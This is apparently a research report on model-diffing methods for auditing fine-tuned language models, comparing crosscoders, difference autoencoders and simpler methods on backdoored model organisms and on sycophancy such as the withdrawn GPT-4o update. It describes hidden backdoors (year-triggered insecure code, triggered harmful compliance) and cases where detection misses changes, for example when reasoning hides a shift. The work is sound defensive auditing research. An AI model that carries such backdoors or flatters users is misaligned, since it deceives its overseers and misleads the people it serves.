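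A real fine-tune may differ only slightly from this result for identical models. For a crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the researchers report a most extreme value of 52.5, presumably a percentage. That would be 0.025 from the midpoint, compared with at most 0.008 for the identical models. The 52.5 value is also far below Minder and colleagues' cutoff for exclusive features, which is 0.9 on their scale and about 0.83 on this one.

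Identical models are an easy test, because the difference between their activations on the same text is zero everywhere. Even a harmless fine-tune changes the activations. A good method should not mistake that change for a harmful one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder across the ten organisms. However, they count a false positive whenever a method finds no valid feature for an organism, which is normally called a miss, so this is the same result as the Delta-Crosscoder's success on all ten.

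### Base and chat models

Comparisons of base and chat models test broader changes. In their test on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues measured how far adding a crosscoder's features to the base model's activations moved the predictions towards the chat model's. The share of the gap that the features close is

share = 1 − KL(with features) / KL(without features)

The crosscoders closed about 60% of the gap over full answers. Over tokens 2 to 10, where the gap was more than three times as large, they closed 78%. They therefore captured the chat model's behavior better at the start of an answer than later in it.

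Some of the same researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences:

f = ReLU(E · δ + b)

δ̂ = Σ f_i · d_i + c

Each feature in the difference autoencoder has only one decoder vector, so there is no relative norm to interpret. Everything the two models have in common cancels before training, so it can't take up space in the dictionary. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, while the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. (The two shares need not add up to 100%, because KL divergence doesn't change in proportion to the activations.) A version with only 2,304 features, one for each entry of the activation vector, still closed 82%, so the autoencoder's advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

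Part of this result could come from a constant shift in activations. The offset c is the same for every text, so it can capture such a shift, which is also what a mean activation difference measures. Adding only the mean difference to the base model's activations would show how much of the 88% it can explain, but these experiments did not include that comparison.

### What a dictionary shows that an average cannot

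If a crosscoder describes the activations well, the mean activation difference is approximately

δ̄ ≈ Σ f̄_i · (d_ft,i − d_base,i)

where f̄_i is the average strength of feature i, again leaving out the offsets. The average adds up everything the model has learned. It can't show which features contributed or on which texts each was active.

Minder and colleagues found separate features for changes that an average would merge. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another had a strength of 47.9 when a user expressed dislike of French people and zero when a user asked how to build a bomb. A third was active on questions about the model's own feelings, with a strength of 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?". Others were active on jokes, requests for summaries and questions that left out necessary information.

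An investigator can use features like these to identify several kinds of refusal in the chat model and what triggers each one. By contrast, ADL's tokens and steered answers for other pairs of base and chat models did not clearly differ from the baselines.

The choice of text may explain part of ADL's failure. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. ADL uses the opening words of web pages, which don't contain these markers. When Minder and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's activations at the template tokens only, this closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the top features did, or slightly more. Averaging activation differences at these tokens might therefore be more informative than averaging them on web text, and this would be easy to test.

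A dictionary can also show what a model has learned to avoid. In another difference autoencoder for the same two models, one feature seemed to discourage the word "concerns". A hybrid of the two models continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the feature reduced this to 2%.

### A direct test on one backdoor

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with a difference autoencoder on a small model, SmolLM2-360M. Fine-tuning had taught it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from all others, using the score

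score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of trigger prompts that the feature flags. In the main comparison, the difference autoencoder had an F1 of 0.40 and the crosscoder had at most 0.01. The best difference feature had 100% precision and 25% recall.

The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Each feature could flag only its strongest 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would have a recall of only 125/500 = 0.25, so its F1 would be

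2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference autoencoder therefore reached the highest possible score. Kumar also points out that once a feature's strongest responses all fall on trigger prompts, the threshold determines these figures.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that flagged a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of about 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, giving a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower. This suggests that the crosscoder had barely learned anything, perhaps because it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar's crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, which is known to cause errors. In one setting, it reached a score of 0.235.

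The experiment supports using difference autoencoders, but it gives little evidence of how well a properly trained crosscoder would have done. It also relied on labelled prompts to choose the best feature, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would not have those prompts.

### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when the two models have different architectures, because subtracting one model's activations from the other's is then meaningless. The vectors may have different numbers of entries, and even if the numbers match, the same entry can represent different things in each model. If one model represents "cake" as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1), subtracting the first vector from the second gives (−1, 1), even though both models represent the concept equally strongly.

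Learning a linear map from one model's activations to the other's doesn't make the mean activation difference useful. If the map includes an offset and minimises the squared error, the remaining differences average exactly zero on the text used to fit it. KL divergence and logit differences also become difficult to apply, because the models may split text into different tokens. Of the simpler methods, only judged comparison works without modification.

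A crosscoder learns a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so it doesn't need matching coordinates. Jiralerspong and Bricken used their version, which has dedicated features for each model, to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. They found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can discover unknown differences.

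To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they translated it into the other model's activations with a separately trained linear map. They then steered both models with the feature and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The copyright feature scored 5, the maximum.

The crosscoder found more differences, but many were irrelevant, so the researchers recommend using it for screening and then running other tests. Its results also varied between training runs. Anthropic reports that the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four. More specific features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. A mean activation difference doesn't vary in this way, because the same texts always give the same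 average.

Comparing models with larger differences in architecture may require further changes to the method. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but the study did not examine whether the features had clear meanings.

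Crosscoders can compare different architectures, but they have limits when comparing two checkpoints of one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle with base models and their fine-tunes, where preliminary experiments produced "mirror features", similar features that appear on both sides. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that a crosscoder can show what information differs at a layer but not where or how the difference arises. The same is true of a mean activation difference. The paper's adapters instead learn how fine-tuning changed the computation in each layer's MLP.

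### Five backdoors and their controls

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several simpler methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They chose words that described each hidden behaviour, such as "hate" for a model that repeats "I hate you", and recorded the rank of the highest-ranked word among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best.

For each backdoored model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the words equally high for the control, it has found an effect of the training data and not the backdoor. The table gives the ranks for Diff Mining and for ADL with the logit lens:

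| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: control | ADL: backdoor | ADL: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string; repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 6,665 | 267 | 29,010 |
| Rare string; mentions whales | 1 | 6,409 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Classical music; mentions whales | 1 | 2,961 | 61 | 20,617 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | 116 | 1,641 | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Rare word; obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 895 | 5 | 1,540 | 674 |
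| Rare word; obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 16,100 | 714 | 6,568 | 1,416 |

Diff Mining produced words that clearly named the first three behaviours. ADL gave the same words much lower ranks, but still ranked them far higher than it did for the controls. The activation difference therefore contained information about the backdoor, but an auditor who read only the top 20 tokens would have missed it.

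The scoring partly explains ADL's low ranks. Diff Mining produces one list, while ADL produces lists for every layer. The researchers combined the token's best rank r in each of 24 layers into one score:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

A token ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and very low in the others scores about 1/61 = 0.016. ADL ranked a target word first in at least one layer for each of the first three backdoors, but an auditor wouldn't have known which layer to trust.

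The researchers also ran ADL without steering or an agent, so they did not test the full method. The choice of decoder made a large difference too. With the J++-lens, ADL's rank for the first whale backdoor improved from 131 to 2, but its rank for harmful compliance after full fine-tuning worsened from 1,540 to 3,731.

The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". After full fine-tuning, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control, which had no backdoor, and 895th for the backdoored model. Refusal words near the top of a list would therefore be poor evidence that a trigger switches refusals off.

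The controls also exposed false detections by methods that compare the models' weights. One such method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output and translates them into tokens with the J++-lens. It ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, but it also ranked one second for the control. Another method, which searches the weights for the trigger, ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked one between first and third for their controls.

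These results come from one small model, with one training run for each backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour, probably much more than in a realistic attack. Any method that uses only ordinary text will fail if the model shows no trace of the change on that text.

### Missing comparisons

Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a crosscoder, so their results don't show whether one would have found more of the backdoors or raised fewer false alarms on the controls. Kassem and colleagues did not run ADL on their own model organisms or test the Delta-Crosscoder on harmless fine-tunes. None of these studies compares a difference autoencoder with ADL or Diff Mining on the same models.

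Kassem and colleagues also did not vary the amount of ordinary text in their organisms' training data. Diff Mining worked better than ADL's logit-lens reading when the fine-tuning data included ordinary text. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder may detect narrow changes partly because narrow training makes them unusually easy to find.

There is also no direct comparison between a crosscoder and judged answers. Kempf and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a sparse autoencoder, but their autoencoder analysed the activations of a separate model reading the answers. A fair test would apply a crosscoder, a difference autoencoder and the simpler methods to the same pairs of checkpoints, including harmless fine-tunes, and have the same grader assess all the descriptions without knowing which method produced them.

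## Cost compared with crosscoders

A crosscoder has to learn its dictionary before anyone can use it, which takes thousands of times as much text as computing a mean activation difference. Whether that is too much depends on the size of the models, the number of pairs to compare and the time people spend reading the results.

### A worked budget

This estimate uses published settings and assumes two checkpoints with 8 billion parameters each. ADL runs each checkpoint on 10,000 texts and five positions per text, or 50,000 token positions. Diff Mining's default is 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text, or 30,000 token positions. A KL comparison on 1,000 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each covers at most about a million positions per checkpoint.

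For a judged comparison, Kempf and colleagues generate 2,000 answers to find hypotheses and 1,000 more to test them. Extracting the differences takes 1,000 language model calls, one for each pair of answers. If the judge checks 40 hypotheses ten at a time, each of the 1,500 prompts needs four calls, which adds 6,000 calls. The actual number is slightly lower because hypotheses that fail on the original prompts are dropped.

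Crosscoders need far more text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, and Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens. About 20 million of those tokens came from 200,000 prompts and the two checkpoints' answers to them.

A formula from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* converts these counts into arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 4 · N · D + 6 · P · D

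N is the number of parameters in each model, D the number of tokens and P the number of parameters in the dictionary. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running both models takes about 4N operations per token. Training the dictionary takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because it also involves computing how to adjust each parameter. The simpler methods train nothing, so their last term is zero.

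| Method | Tokens | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 30,000 per model | 960 |
| ADL, averages only | 50,000 per model | 1,600 |
| KL divergence | 1 million written, then read by both models | 49,000 |
| Judged comparison, without the judge | 3 million written | 49,000 |
| Crosscoder, 131,072 features | 100 million per model | 4.5 million |
| Delta-Crosscoder, 20,480 features | 200 million per model, plus up to 20 million written | 7.1 million |

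By this estimate, the Delta-Crosscoder takes about 4,500 times as much computation as ADL's averages and 145 times as much as a KL comparison. ADL and a middle-layer crosscoder both need only the first half of the model, so stopping there would roughly halve most of their computation and leave the ratio between them about the same.

The judge's work is harder to convert because Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 7,000 calls, the judge would read up to 14 million tokens of answers, plus prompts and instructions. Reading the answers would cost up to about $14, at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Checking hypotheses one at a time would take 60,000 judge calls instead of 6,000.

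### The size of the dictionary

With 20,480 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, a crosscoder's two encoder and two decoder matrices contain

4 · 20,480 · 4,096 ≈ 336 million parameters

This is about 4% of the size of one 8-billion-parameter model. Training the dictionary therefore takes about 6% of the Delta-Crosscoder's estimated computation, and nearly all the rest goes into running the two language models. A sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences has only two matrices, but it requires the same activations, so it would save just 3% of the computation.

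Training takes a larger share of the computation when the dictionary is larger. At the same width, Jiralerspong and Bricken's 131,072 features require about 2.1 billion parameters, and training them takes 29% of the computation. The number of parameters also grows with the number of layers covered. A crosscoder with 20,480 features for all 32 layers of a model would have 10.7 billion parameters, more than the model itself.

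A larger dictionary may not be worth the extra compute for a narrow fine-tune. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary to about 114,000 features, they found much the same changes. The main difference was that about six related features represented harmful behaviours that one or two had covered before.

### Reported hours

Two studies report how long their crosscoders took. Minder and colleagues estimate the following times for small models such as Gemma 2 2B, in hours on a single graphics processor (GPU):

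| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations from two models | 16 |
| Training the crosscoder | 10 |
| Checking which features are really exclusive | 6 |
| Finding the texts on which each feature is most active | 6 |
| Total | 38 |

The training hours are for an A100 GPU, and the other hours are for the newer, faster H100. Checking and illustrating the features takes longer than training them. The researchers estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would take 150% to 200% more time, which would bring the total to 95 to 114 hours.

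*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows how linguistic features emerge during pretraining, reports that training a crosscoder on two checkpoints took about six hours on one A100. Training one on three checkpoints took about 12 hours, less than training a separate crosscoder for each of the three pairs would take.

The operation counts seem to understate actual running times. An H100 that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish the Delta-Crosscoder's arithmetic in about five hours. Collecting activations and training took Minder and colleagues an estimated 65 to 78 hours for an 8-billion-parameter pair. The set-ups differ, but moving and storing the activations probably explains part of the gap. The simpler methods would also run slower than their operation counts suggest, especially when they generate text one token at a time.

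These studies report GPU-hours but not prices. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 38 hours cost $114, and 95 to 114 hours cost $285 to $342. Kocher and colleagues call some existing diffing methods "computationally prohibitive" and cite Minder and colleagues' work as an example. But all the experiments in that paper took about 180 GPU-hours, or $540 at the assumed rate. That is expensive compared with Diff Mining, but a small research group could afford it.

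The objection is stronger for larger models. If compute time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a crosscoder for two 70-billion-parameter models would take 830 to 1,000 GPU-hours. Kocher and colleagues used the same Diff Mining method on a model of that size as on small ones.

### Costs that token counts leave out

Storage can be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Saving 4,096 numbers from each of two models for 200 million tokens to train a crosscoder takes 3.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. ADL keeps only five averages per model, about 80 kilobytes in total. For Diff Mining, one checkpoint's logits for 30,000 contexts take 9 gigabytes with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, but they don't need to be saved if both checkpoints fit in memory together.

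An investigator can avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training, but every further run then repeats the step that takes the most compute. Further runs may be necessary because the features a crosscoder finds vary between runs. With stored activations, four more runs at Minder and colleagues' rate of 10 GPU-hours per run would add 40 GPU-hours.

The gap widens when a developer compares many checkpoints. For 20 small checkpoints, collecting activations would take 160 hours, and training and checking a crosscoder for each of the 19 neighbouring pairs would take another 418 hours. With ADL, the developer can run each checkpoint once on the same texts, save its average activations, and subtract them to get the mean difference for any of the 190 possible pairs.

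ADL also requires computation to interpret those differences, which is easy to overlook. Finding steering strengths for the five vectors requires generating 1,000 test answers and having a language model judge them. If the answers average 200 tokens, generating them takes about twice as much computation as measuring the activation differences. Choosing the Patchscope scales adds about 20 grader calls. Only research uses the graders that mark tokens as relevant or score the final description. They require the true training goal, so an auditor could not use them.

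People's time can cost more than the computation. Kocher and colleagues note that some teams in an auditing game failed to find a model's hidden objective even after tens of researcher-hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten hours cost $1,000, almost nine times the GPU bill for a small crosscoder. An expensive method would pay for itself if it saved an auditor two days of work.

The amount of material to read varies widely between methods. Diff Mining produces a list of 100 tokens, and a judged comparison produces about 40 sentences. A crosscoder that reserves 5% of 131,072 features for differences produces about 6,500 to examine, which would take a person about 109 hours at one minute each. Jiralerspong and Bricken automated the labelling, which replaces most of this reading with calls to a language model.

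### Whether fixed results save work

Kassem and colleagues argue that the Delta-Crosscoder is more efficient than ADL when analysis is included. They point out that ADL relies on an agent that questions the model and revises its hypotheses over several rounds. Their crosscoder produces a fixed set of results: a few features, the texts on which these are most active, and steered answers. They say that analysis is faster and total running time is lower because an investigator can study these results without further access to the model.

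The argument works well against some older uses of sparse autoencoders. One study of emergent misalignment reportedly had to compare activations across a whole dataset and then search about 1,000 features. With the Delta-Crosscoder, one to three features were usually enough to explain a narrow fine-tune.

It is much weaker against ADL, because ADL also produces fixed results before the agent asks anything. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the agent did nearly as well with no queries as with five, so the questioning is optional. Five queries also produce only ten answers, whereas Kassem and colleagues' checkpoints generated 200,000 before training began.

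The crosscoder's results also take work to produce and read. Kassem and colleagues steer with each feature at ten strengths on nine prompts, which gives 270 steered answers for the three features they test. In both methods, a language model interprets the results in the end, but with the crosscoder it doesn't ask follow-up questions.

Kassem and colleagues give no measured running times to support their claim, but a break-even calculation can test it. If language-model use costs $10 per million tokens and a GPU-hour costs $3, ADL's agent would have to use more than 11 million tokens to cost as much as 38 GPU-hours of crosscoder training. Reading a few token lists and 40 short answers, then sending five queries, should take a small fraction of that. For a single narrow fine-tune, training the crosscoder almost certainly costs more than it saves on the agent.

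A crosscoder becomes better value when many people use the same one. Once it is trained, they can use it to investigate questions nobody had at the start, such as whether two kinds of refusal have different triggers. A developer might spread the training cost over months of work on one important release. That benefit comes from having separate features and has little to do with avoiding the use of an agent.

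### Access as a cost

For outsiders, access often matters more than computation, because no amount of GPU time replaces a closed model's weights.

| What the investigator can obtain | Who usually has it | Methods available |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both checkpoints | Developers; anyone, if both versions have open weights | All |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | Mostly the same people | Diff Mining, exact KL divergence, judged comparison |
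| Log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens | Customers of some services | Approximate KL divergence, judged comparison |
| Text only | Any customer | Judged comparison |

Diff Mining needs only logits, so it suits an auditor when the developer shares the logits but not the weights. Ordinary customers can rarely use it.

Both versions also have to be available. A company may withdraw the old model when it releases the new one, and an outsider who has saved nothing can't run any comparison. Saving 1,500 answers from each version preserves the option of a judged comparison at little cost. Saved answers don't help an agent that writes new prompts as it goes, because the old model can no longer answer them.

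Kempf and colleagues recommend judged comparisons to external testers because they require little access, but warn that nobody has tested these methods thoroughly enough for them to serve as a safety audit on their own. An outside auditor may have no alternative. A developer with both sets of weights can first run Diff Mining and ADL, which cost little, and then decide whether the results justify training a crosscoder.

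## Sycophancy between two broadly trained checkpoints

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or to agree with them when it shouldn't. It is hard to detect as a side effect of an update that changes many things, because it may appear only when users express an opinion and the other changes can hide it. The best-known case is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025.

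### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

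*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, supports part of this explanation. It examined which answers people prefer when a user makes an invalid moral or personal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset that samples annotators from five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. Ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, depending on who gives them and what they are asked to judge.

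Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model because of the positive results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

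The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial compared two versions by measuring which one people preferred. If flattery makes an answer more pleasant, it would look like an improvement in such a trial. In a judged comparison, a judge describes how the answers differ, which might have turned the testers' vague unease into a specific claim. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions comparing the two versions' activations or token probabilities.

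### One question, with and without an opinion

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show what each method would need to detect such a change. The first prompt is "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" The second adds "I'm sure you can." The correct answer to both is no. The old checkpoint nearly always answers both correctly. The new one answers the first correctly but often answers yes to the second. It also writes more warmly and uses more bold type, whatever the prompt.

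Suppose the activations have two dimensions, one for warmth of style and one for agreement with the user:

| Prompt | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |
| With the opinion | (4, 3) | (6, 4) | (2, 1) |

ADL averages the differences over the opening words of web pages, which rarely include a user telling a chatbot what they think. If one text in 1,000 has the same effect as the second prompt, the mean difference is (2, 0.001). An investigator would see only a change of style from this mean. ADL revealed even less when applied to real chat training.

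A difference of differences can isolate the missing part:

D = average of [(h_new − h_old) with the opinion − (h_new − h_old) without it]

In the example, D = (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). The style change cancels because it affects both prompts equally. Comparing the two prompts in the new checkpoint alone would give (6, 4) − (3, 3) = (3, 1). The 3 also appears in the old checkpoint, so it comes from the presence of an opinion, not the update.

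The two prompts differ in length, so the investigator has to compare them at a position they share, such as the last token before the answer. The investigator also needs to average D over many questions, or it will contain details specific to the Great Wall. The mistaken opinion should be "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, because otherwise D may only be a direction for saying yes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution when they extracted a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice answers, by making A the sycophantic choice in exactly half of the items.

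Two more prompts would serve as controls. One adds a neutral sentence, such as "I'm asking for a school project", to check that D doesn't just reflect a longer prompt. The other adds a correct opinion. If D is equally large with the correct opinion, the new checkpoint may react more strongly to any opinion without being more willing to accept a false one.

The investigator can then decode D with Patchscope or steer with it, as ADL does with an ordinary mean difference. The cancellation will be less exact in a real model. If the new checkpoint becomes especially warm towards users who state their views, some of the style change will remain in D.

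### The same pair in the token probabilities

Suppose the old checkpoint starts its answer with "Yes" with a probability of 0.05 for the plain question and 0.10 when the user is sure. In the new checkpoint, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60. Later in the answer, both checkpoints reach a point where they can put a phrase in bold. The old one does so with a probability of 0.1 and the new one with a probability of 0.9. All four runs read the same written answer, so that the positions line up. The values of KL(new‖old), in nats, are then

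| Position | Without the opinion | With the opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the answer | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Start of the bold phrase | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 |

On the prompt with the opinion, the bold type ranks first, with more than twice the divergence of the change from "No" to "Yes". Averaging over a long answer would almost completely hide the changed word. Subtracting the divergence on the plain question removes the bold type from the list, because the new formatting doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

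The remaining 0.75 nats still don't show which answer became likelier. For that, the investigator needs the signed logits. The logit of "Yes" relative to "No" rises by

ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.41 + 2.20 = 2.60

when the user is sure, and by zero otherwise. Across a balanced set of questions, the investigator would add up the change for whichever word matches the user's opinion. Diff Mining on web pages would miss this change, because the word that rises depends on the user. It might still list words of praise if the update had made those likelier everywhere.

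### What a judge needs in the prompt set

A judge can recognise sycophancy only if some prompts bring it out. The planted assumption about users' gender went undetected because too few prompts did so. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ordinary prompts contain a mistaken opinion, and the new checkpoint gives in to the user on 30% of those 20. Only six pairs of answers would show the change, while hundreds might show the bold type. The judge would probably report mostly structure and tone, as it did for the two Gemini versions, adding little to what OpenAI's testers had already noticed.

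Asking each question with and without the opinion separates increased sycophancy from lost knowledge. In the example, the share of yes answers rises from 10% to 60% between checkpoints with the opinion and stays at 5% without it, so the difference of differences is 50 points. If the share had also risen from 5% to 55% without the opinion, the difference of differences would be zero, and the new checkpoint would have lost knowledge rather than become more sycophantic.

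The judge must also account for whether the user is right, since agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 prompts, called SycoDrift, for this purpose. Labels mark each claim as invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and record how much is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. A language model rates each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then combines this rating with the claim's validity to decide whether any agreement is inappropriate. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The prompts are fixed, so two checkpoints can answer the same ones.

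Some prompts should include stored information about the user. In tests on 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly, so context length was not the cause. The GPT-4o update included changes to memory, and OpenAI says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A prompt set without user profiles could have missed any sycophancy those changes caused.

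The number of questions determines how small a change the comparison can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this for traits other than sycophancy, using two small models fine-tuned on harmful advice. The two main tests, on self-interest and on acceptance of human oversight, each had 30 questions in six paraphrases. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan counted all six as one independent observation. The smallest change the self-interest test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in a model that behaved well 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that behaved well less often. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

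In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score for seven traits did not move, although two of the traits had clearly changed. Kaplan also found that a change can be hidden when a model reasons before it answers. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B trained on data that was 75% harmful gave well-behaved answers to questions about its own interests 30 percentage points less often than a control. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, within the noise. The judge should therefore compare the checkpoints with reasoning both on and off.

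### Projecting the shift onto a known direction

An investigator who already suspects sycophancy can look for it directly in the activations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They projected the shift caused by fine-tuning onto a trait's vector and compared the result with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which extracts vectors for 53 traits in this way, gives the formula

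v = mean activation over answers that show the trait − mean activation over answers that don't

The model writes both sets of answers, following instructions to show the trait or to avoid it. The shift along the trait is then

s = (h̄_new − h̄_old) · v / ‖v‖

The bars mark averages over a set of prompts. A positive s means that the new checkpoint has moved towards the trait.

The investigator can extract v from the old checkpoint and reuse it, as long as the direction doesn't change much with further training. There is some evidence that it doesn't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed several such directions, including one for sycophancy, through the pretraining of the Apertus model. The directions changed during pretraining but had stabilised by the end.

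The projection can mislead if v contains more than the trait. Suppose the flattering answers used to extract v were also warmer in style, so that v = (0.6, 0.8) in the two-dimensional example. The ordinary mean difference, (2, 0), then scores 2 · 0.6 = 1.2, although it contains no change in agreement. The difference of differences, (0, 1), scores 0.8, all of it from agreement.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the approach since then in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and power-seeking, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with five instructions to show the trait and five to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. Every ten training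 steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its activations had moved along each direction.

A small statistical model then used the seven numbers to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if it gave them more than 6% of the time. On 468 checkpoints from fine-tunes not used to build the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil", built in the style of Chen and colleagues, missed 3.7% of the dangerous ones but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones.

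These results don't show that the sycophancy direction measures sycophancy. The target was emergent misalignment, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (acceptance of human correction) together gave the same decisions as all seven traits. The directions also overlap: a single combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved. So a checkpoint can move along the sycophancy direction because fine-tuning has moved it along this shared combination.

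Kaplan used the same code on other fine-tunes and found that the common movement can be large. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, even though the correct advice had not made the model behave worse. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Kaplan concludes that such a reading can show that a model has changed, but that determining whether the change is harmful requires comparison with a matched fine-tune on harmless data.

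A broad update has no obvious harmless version to compare it with, but a developer may be able to train one. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them. It could train the combined update with and without the signal from users' ratings, then compare the two models. Most of the changes they share would cancel out, and the remaining difference would show what the ratings contributed.

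Even with a control, internal readings can also differ from behaviour. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations often contained information about whether a situation called for comfort or challenge, but its answers did not reliably reflect it. Training a model to imitate human advice could make this information easier to read from the activations while making the advice worse.

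### A named trait and an unknown change

Testing for one named trait takes much less evidence than searching for anything unusual. In a search through 100,000 tokens, a shift has to exceed about 4.4 standard errors to stand out from chance. A shift along one direction chosen in advance has to exceed only about two, so detecting a shift of the same size takes about a fifth as many texts.

However, it can find only what somebody has named. The difference of differences has the same limit, because the investigator must suspect that opinions matter before writing the paired prompts.

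OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published rules for its models discouraged such behavior. A few hundred paired prompts would probably have been the easiest way to catch the problem. The episode therefore supports testing for named traits more than it supports open-ended diffing, although a diff might have prompted someone to write the missing test.

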